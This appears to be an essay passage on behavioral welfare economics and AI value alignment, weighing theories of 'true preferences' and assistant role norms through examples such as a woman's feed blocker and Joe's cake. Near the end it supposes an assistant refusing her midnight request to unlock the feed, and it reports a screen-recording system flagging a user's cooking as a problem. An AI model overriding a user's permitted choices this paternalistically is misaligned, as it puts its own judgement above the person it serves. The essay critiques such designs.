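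Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that governments and firms should arrange options to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They call this libertarian paternalism, because it steers people without removing any option. It requires a way to tell which choices reflect a person's own judgement.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule for ranking options when a person's choices conflict. An economist first decides which choice situations are relevant to welfare. Option x then ranks above option y if, in those situations, the person never chooses y when x is available. "Ancillary conditions", such as how the options are presented or when the person chooses, may affect the choice but shouldn't affect the economist's evaluation.

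In the morning, the woman chooses an evening without the feed, but at night she chooses the feed. If both choices count, neither option ranks above the other, and the rule gives an assistant no guidance. If the economist excludes her night choices, sleep ranks above the feed, and if he excludes her morning choices, the order reverses. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that the theory of preference can't determine which conditions to exclude, so that judgement has to come from outside it. The rule is still useful when independent evidence shows that someone misunderstood her options, as Sam did.

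Other economists have published lists of warning signs. According to Špecián, Beshears and colleagues distrust choices that are passive, complex, spread over time, made with little experience, or influenced by marketing. The woman's scrolling fits several of these descriptions, especially if the feed plays the next video automatically. But her decision to install the blocker is also spread over time, and if she has never used a blocker before, she has less experience with it than with staying up late. An observer who applied the list strictly would reject both choices.

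Hunt Allcott and Sunstein recommend relying on choices that are well informed, considered and active, and on long-run choices when people are biased towards the present. The last rule would favour the blocker. Špecián replies that preferring long-run choices is itself a value judgement, and that people may report long-run preferences because they sound respectable. The second objection applies less to a blocker the woman installed in private than it would to her answer to a survey.

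### Joe and the rational agent inside him

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden have a more basic objection to true preferences. DesRoches explains it with an example in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*. Joe is in a cafeteria and can afford either cake or fruit. He takes the cake when it is prominently displayed. Daniel Hausman asks us to suppose that Joe generally cares more about his health and appearance than about the pleasure of sweet food, and that he regrets his occasional binges. It seems to follow that Joe truly prefers fruit.

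Infante and colleagues add that Joe also thinks small pleasures matter. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but he thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. At the counter he has to judge whether this is a time for resolve or spontaneity, and what he sees affects his judgement. He favours spontaneity in front of the cake and resolve later, in front of a mirror. Anyone who says the mirror brings out his true preference assumes that inside Joe there is a perfectly rational agent with a settled answer, which the cake display distorted. Infante and colleagues see no scientifically defensible way to distinguish the parts of Joe's psychology that represent his real aims from the parts that are flaws.

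Hausman replies that ordinary people can reason about what they want outside any particular situation, and that Joe can confirm or deny what others say about his true preferences. He also suggests an experiment in which the cake and the fruit are equally prominent, people have equal information about each, and nothing impairs their deliberation. If most choose cake, that is evidence that most of them prefer it.

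The experiment would remove one influence on Joe's choice by displaying the options equally, but he might still choose cake before lunch and fruit after seeing a doctor. His ability to confirm a preference doesn't help much either if he confirms different preferences at the counter and in front of a mirror. Hausman's reply works better when a person gives the same answer wherever he is asked. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that shoppers truly prefer to pay less for an identical product, and that those who pick a more expensive tariff have made a mistake.

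The criticism also applies to values defined by reflection. The woman might reach one conclusion when she reflects at breakfast and another when she reflects just as carefully on a lonely evening. In that case there would be no single answer to find, even with a better method.

### Commitments, and lapses they permit

DesRoches tries to identify true preferences without assuming that people have a rational agent hidden inside them. In his example, Joe is committed to the value of his health, meaning that he feels positively about it, thinks he has good reasons for it, would still endorse it after reflection, and treats it as a fairly fixed point when he makes plans. Joe's choices express a "values-based preference" when they fit a plan that rests on such a commitment. The evidence for this preference is therefore Joe's pattern of choices over time, together with what he endorses.

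This is meant to answer the objection from weakness of will. A sophisticated Joe could drink a litre of water before entering the cafeteria to dull his craving. A resolute Joe would keep to his plan and get the fruit without the discomfort. DesRoches concludes that Joe does better to be resolute. The woman's blocker is like the litre of water, a nuisance she wouldn't need if she could rely on her resolve.

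Joe may still eat cake sometimes. If his plan covers a hundred meals, one slice hardly makes it unhealthy, though DesRoches admits that no sharp line separates a healthy pattern from an unhealthy one. Joe may also reconsider his commitment and give it up. Finally, he may depart from his plan for a special occasion. For these cases, DesRoches borrows the philosopher David Gauthier's test that Joe should act on a strong momentary desire only if he would be willing, at that moment, to act on every desire of equal strength.

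The woman's numbers show how the test works. At midnight, scrolling tonight is worth +2 to her, but each later night like it is worth −3, as in her morning sum. If giving in tonight means giving in on even one later night, the total is at most −1 and she should go to bed. Now suppose she is watching a friend's wedding streamed from abroad, which is worth 20 instead of 10, for the same 16 units of tiredness the next day. She would gain 12 tonight and 2 on each later night as good as this one, so she should stay up. If the evening were worth 14, she would gain 6 tonight and lose 1 on each later night like it, so she should stay up only if she expects fewer than six more such nights.

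This improves on a rule that always favours the plan, and it allows for Joe's spontaneity. However, a machine would need to know how much each evening is worth to her, which her choices don't reveal. From one late night, it couldn't tell whether she was taking a late night her plan permitted, making a justified exception or giving in. DesRoches says that working out how to infer these preferences is a separate task, and that his account covers only people who have such commitments. A stable, sincere commitment can also be mistaken, as Huckleberry Finn's respect for Miss Watson's property may have been.

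### Asking how a choice came about

In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) proposes interviewing people about what they were looking for when they chose. People decide what to pay attention to before they pick an option, and that decision determines which options they notice. Someone trying to be witty notices openings for jokes that a friend trying to be precise would miss. Edelman calls a habit of paying attention to certain things an attentional policy.

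His interview has three stages:

1. The interviewer checks that the person really has the policy. Someone who says she tries to be open with her friends should remember recent chances to be open, including some she didn't take, and know when openness would be out of place.
2. The interviewer asks why she has it. She may watch the road only to avoid a crash, in which case the policy is instrumental. Or she may think that openness is part of what makes a good friendship. One test is whether she would gladly let a clone do it for her. She would probably let the clone watch the road, but not confide in her friends. Edelman counts only policies of the second sort as values.
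3. The interviewer asks whether that policy guided the choice. If it did, Edelman calls the choice meaningful and would count it in measures of welfare. He would treat other choices differently.

Edelman's example is Janet, who takes a miserable job because her children need to eat. She says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If she looked for many ways of taking responsibility and this was one of them, her choice expressed a value. If she was looking for any job that paid, it mostly expressed her lack of options, and what she prefers is a better situation. Edelman's method addresses the objection about where preferences come from because it doesn't treat a choice made under pressure as an endorsement. It would have helped with Jayamma, who accepted unequal pay at the brick kiln.

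But the clone test seems to identify what a person wants to do herself, which is just part of what she values. Janet would surely be delighted if a clone, or anyone else, fed her children, so by this test her own efforts to feed them are merely instrumental. Yet few things can matter more to her than that they eat. A job-search assistant that ignored her application because it wasn't meaningful would let her down.

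Edelman acknowledges that the interviews require introspection and fluency, and that the answers are harder to check than purchase records. He says the signs of a value almost always occur together but gives no data, and the draft's section for a sample interview is empty.

In a 2025 paper on full-stack alignment, Edelman and many coauthors argue for "thick models of value", which are structured descriptions of what people care about and why. They want these models to distinguish values from fads and addictions, represent values that people hold collectively, and guide decisions in new situations. A ranking can show that someone puts health first, but not that she wants to be well for her children. An assistant that knew her reason could recognize that a fitness plan that takes her away from them every evening defeats its purpose.

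In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024, and found that most didn't define values and used preferences as a stand-in. Thick models, like laundering, rely on an outside judgement, since Edelman and colleagues say the models should pick out what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility. They answer that anyone who asks about preferences already needs a theory of value, because the number of possible comparisons is infinite and someone has to choose which to ask about. Stating the theory openly at least lets others dispute it. They also describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

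### Inferring motives from a screen

If people find it hard to explain their reasons, a machine might work them out. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what happens on a person's computer screen. Language models describe what the person did, group the descriptions that seem to belong together or conflict, and suggest a motive for each group, first for each day and then across days. The system concluded that one student switched between platforms and browsed social media to cope with difficult work, and did so more often when she felt unsure of it. Dawn, an assistant that uses these conclusions, offered to divide her report into small tasks with planned breaks.

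Zhao and colleagues tested the conclusions on nine people, who each let the system record their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3. For revealing something important about the participant, statements from the new system scored 1.17 on average, compared with −0.37 for statements from an earlier system that mostly reported facts. The new system's statements scored lower for accuracy, 1.30 against 1.72, but that difference could be due to chance. Another twelve people rated actions an assistant might take for them, on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's suggestions scored 4.60 for meeting their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for those of an assistant that knew only about the task. Both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

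These are promising results from small groups, but the participants' agreement is weak evidence that the system found their real motives. People readily accept general descriptions of their character as accurate. One participant said that a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach the same conclusion, which shows that she found it insightful but not that it was true. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Another participant rejected the system's conclusion that she turned to social media and personal errands when she felt pressure at work. Zhao and colleagues class this conclusion as an error, and they may be right. But they also want the system to discover things that people don't know about themselves, and in such cases a person's first reaction can't be the only test.

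The system also makes unstated normative assumptions. It flagged as a problem that one man's evenings of cooking with friends took time from his research. He agreed that the two competed but didn't think anything was wrong, though he briefly wondered whether he cooked too much. Another participant's results were skewed because the recording took place during her spring break. Zhao and colleagues warn about paternalism and overinterpretation, and suggest letting users edit what the system proposes. They didn't test whether following the advice made anyone better off.

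### Norms for the assistant's role

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, would rely less on observed behaviour from the start. They argue that people are fairly good at stating principles of rational choice but bad at following them, so designers should build those principles into AI systems. They also point out that a biased sample of behaviour stays biased however large it grows. But principles of rationality leave many choices open. Requiring the woman to be consistent over time would rule out blocking the feed every morning and unlocking it every night, but she could meet that requirement either by going to bed early every night or by never installing a blocker again.

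Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead meet the standards that suit its job, much as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. For a general assistant, these would be the standards of a good assistant, which admits that it may be wrong about what a person wants. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects her values even when they conflict with a request she makes on impulse. It lets those values change but doesn't manipulate her, and it refuses to harm other people for her.

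This avoids having to choose one version of a person's preferences as the correct one, which was the difficulty in the examples of Bob and Diana. It also addresses malicious preferences, since a good assistant would not carry them out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something similar without describing it that way. When raters mark the more helpful or less harmful of two answers, they are usually judging how well each meets a standard rather than which they would like for themselves.

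Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. They don't think a majority of raters should always decide. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, the people it targets may deserve more say about whether an answer is harmful. Where people can't agree, each group could often run its own system, as long as the systems don't seriously harm outsiders.

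Because real negotiations are slow, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest using norms that people would agree to if they bargained. A designer would have to predict those norms from evidence about what people want, which brings back much of the original problem. Existing agreements are not a safe substitute, because they can exclude the people they affect. Huckleberry Finn's neighbours agreed that runaway slaves should be returned, but Jim, who had run away from slavery, had no part in that agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that fair standards depend on political institutions that give people a real say, and that these still need building. Until then, the companies that make assistants will settle many details of the standards.

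Choice data would still be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferences as proxies for values, informative because people form their preferences from their values and reasons. An assistant that respects a user's values has to learn what they are, and the user's choices are part of the evidence. Role norms change how the assistant uses its conclusions and how much harm a wrong conclusion can do. An assistant that expects to be wrong sometimes will ask before acting, whereas one that maximises an inferred reward might not.

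### What an assistant would do at midnight

Suppose that an assistant controls the woman's blocker, and at midnight she asks it to unlock the feed.

If it follows Allcott and Sunstein's rule about long-run choices, it treats her request as present bias and refuses. The only information it needs from her is the decision she made that morning. It would also refuse on the night of her friend's wedding, unless a programmer had thought of exceptions, and it would enforce the blocker even if she had installed it in a fit of disgust.

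An assistant built on Edelman's interviews would have talked to her earlier, and could ask what she is looking for tonight. If she wants to talk to a friend who is awake in another country, and she sees keeping up with friends as part of the life she wants, the assistant would open her messages. If she only wants to stop feeling restless, it would not count the request as an expression of her values. Edelman doesn't say whether it should then refuse. The assistant would also depend on her answering honestly, when she has a motive to give whichever answer opens the site.

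An assistant that follows role norms might remind her of the morning's decision, ask whether anything has changed, wait ten minutes and then unlock the site if she still wants it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't prescribe this procedure, but it fits their description of a good assistant. An assistant that does this respects both her plan and her right to abandon it, and doesn't need to know whether she is wrong at night or in the morning.

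The outcome still depends heavily on the length of the wait. A one-minute wait will usually give her what she wants at midnight, while a wait until morning, like the one for limits in the phone-use trial, will give her what she wanted at breakfast. She could set the length herself, but she might choose a long wait in the morning and a short one at night. The assistant could also record how often she drops her request during the ten minutes. If she drops it on most nights, her midnight requests probably reflect a passing urge, although she may just have grown tired of waiting.
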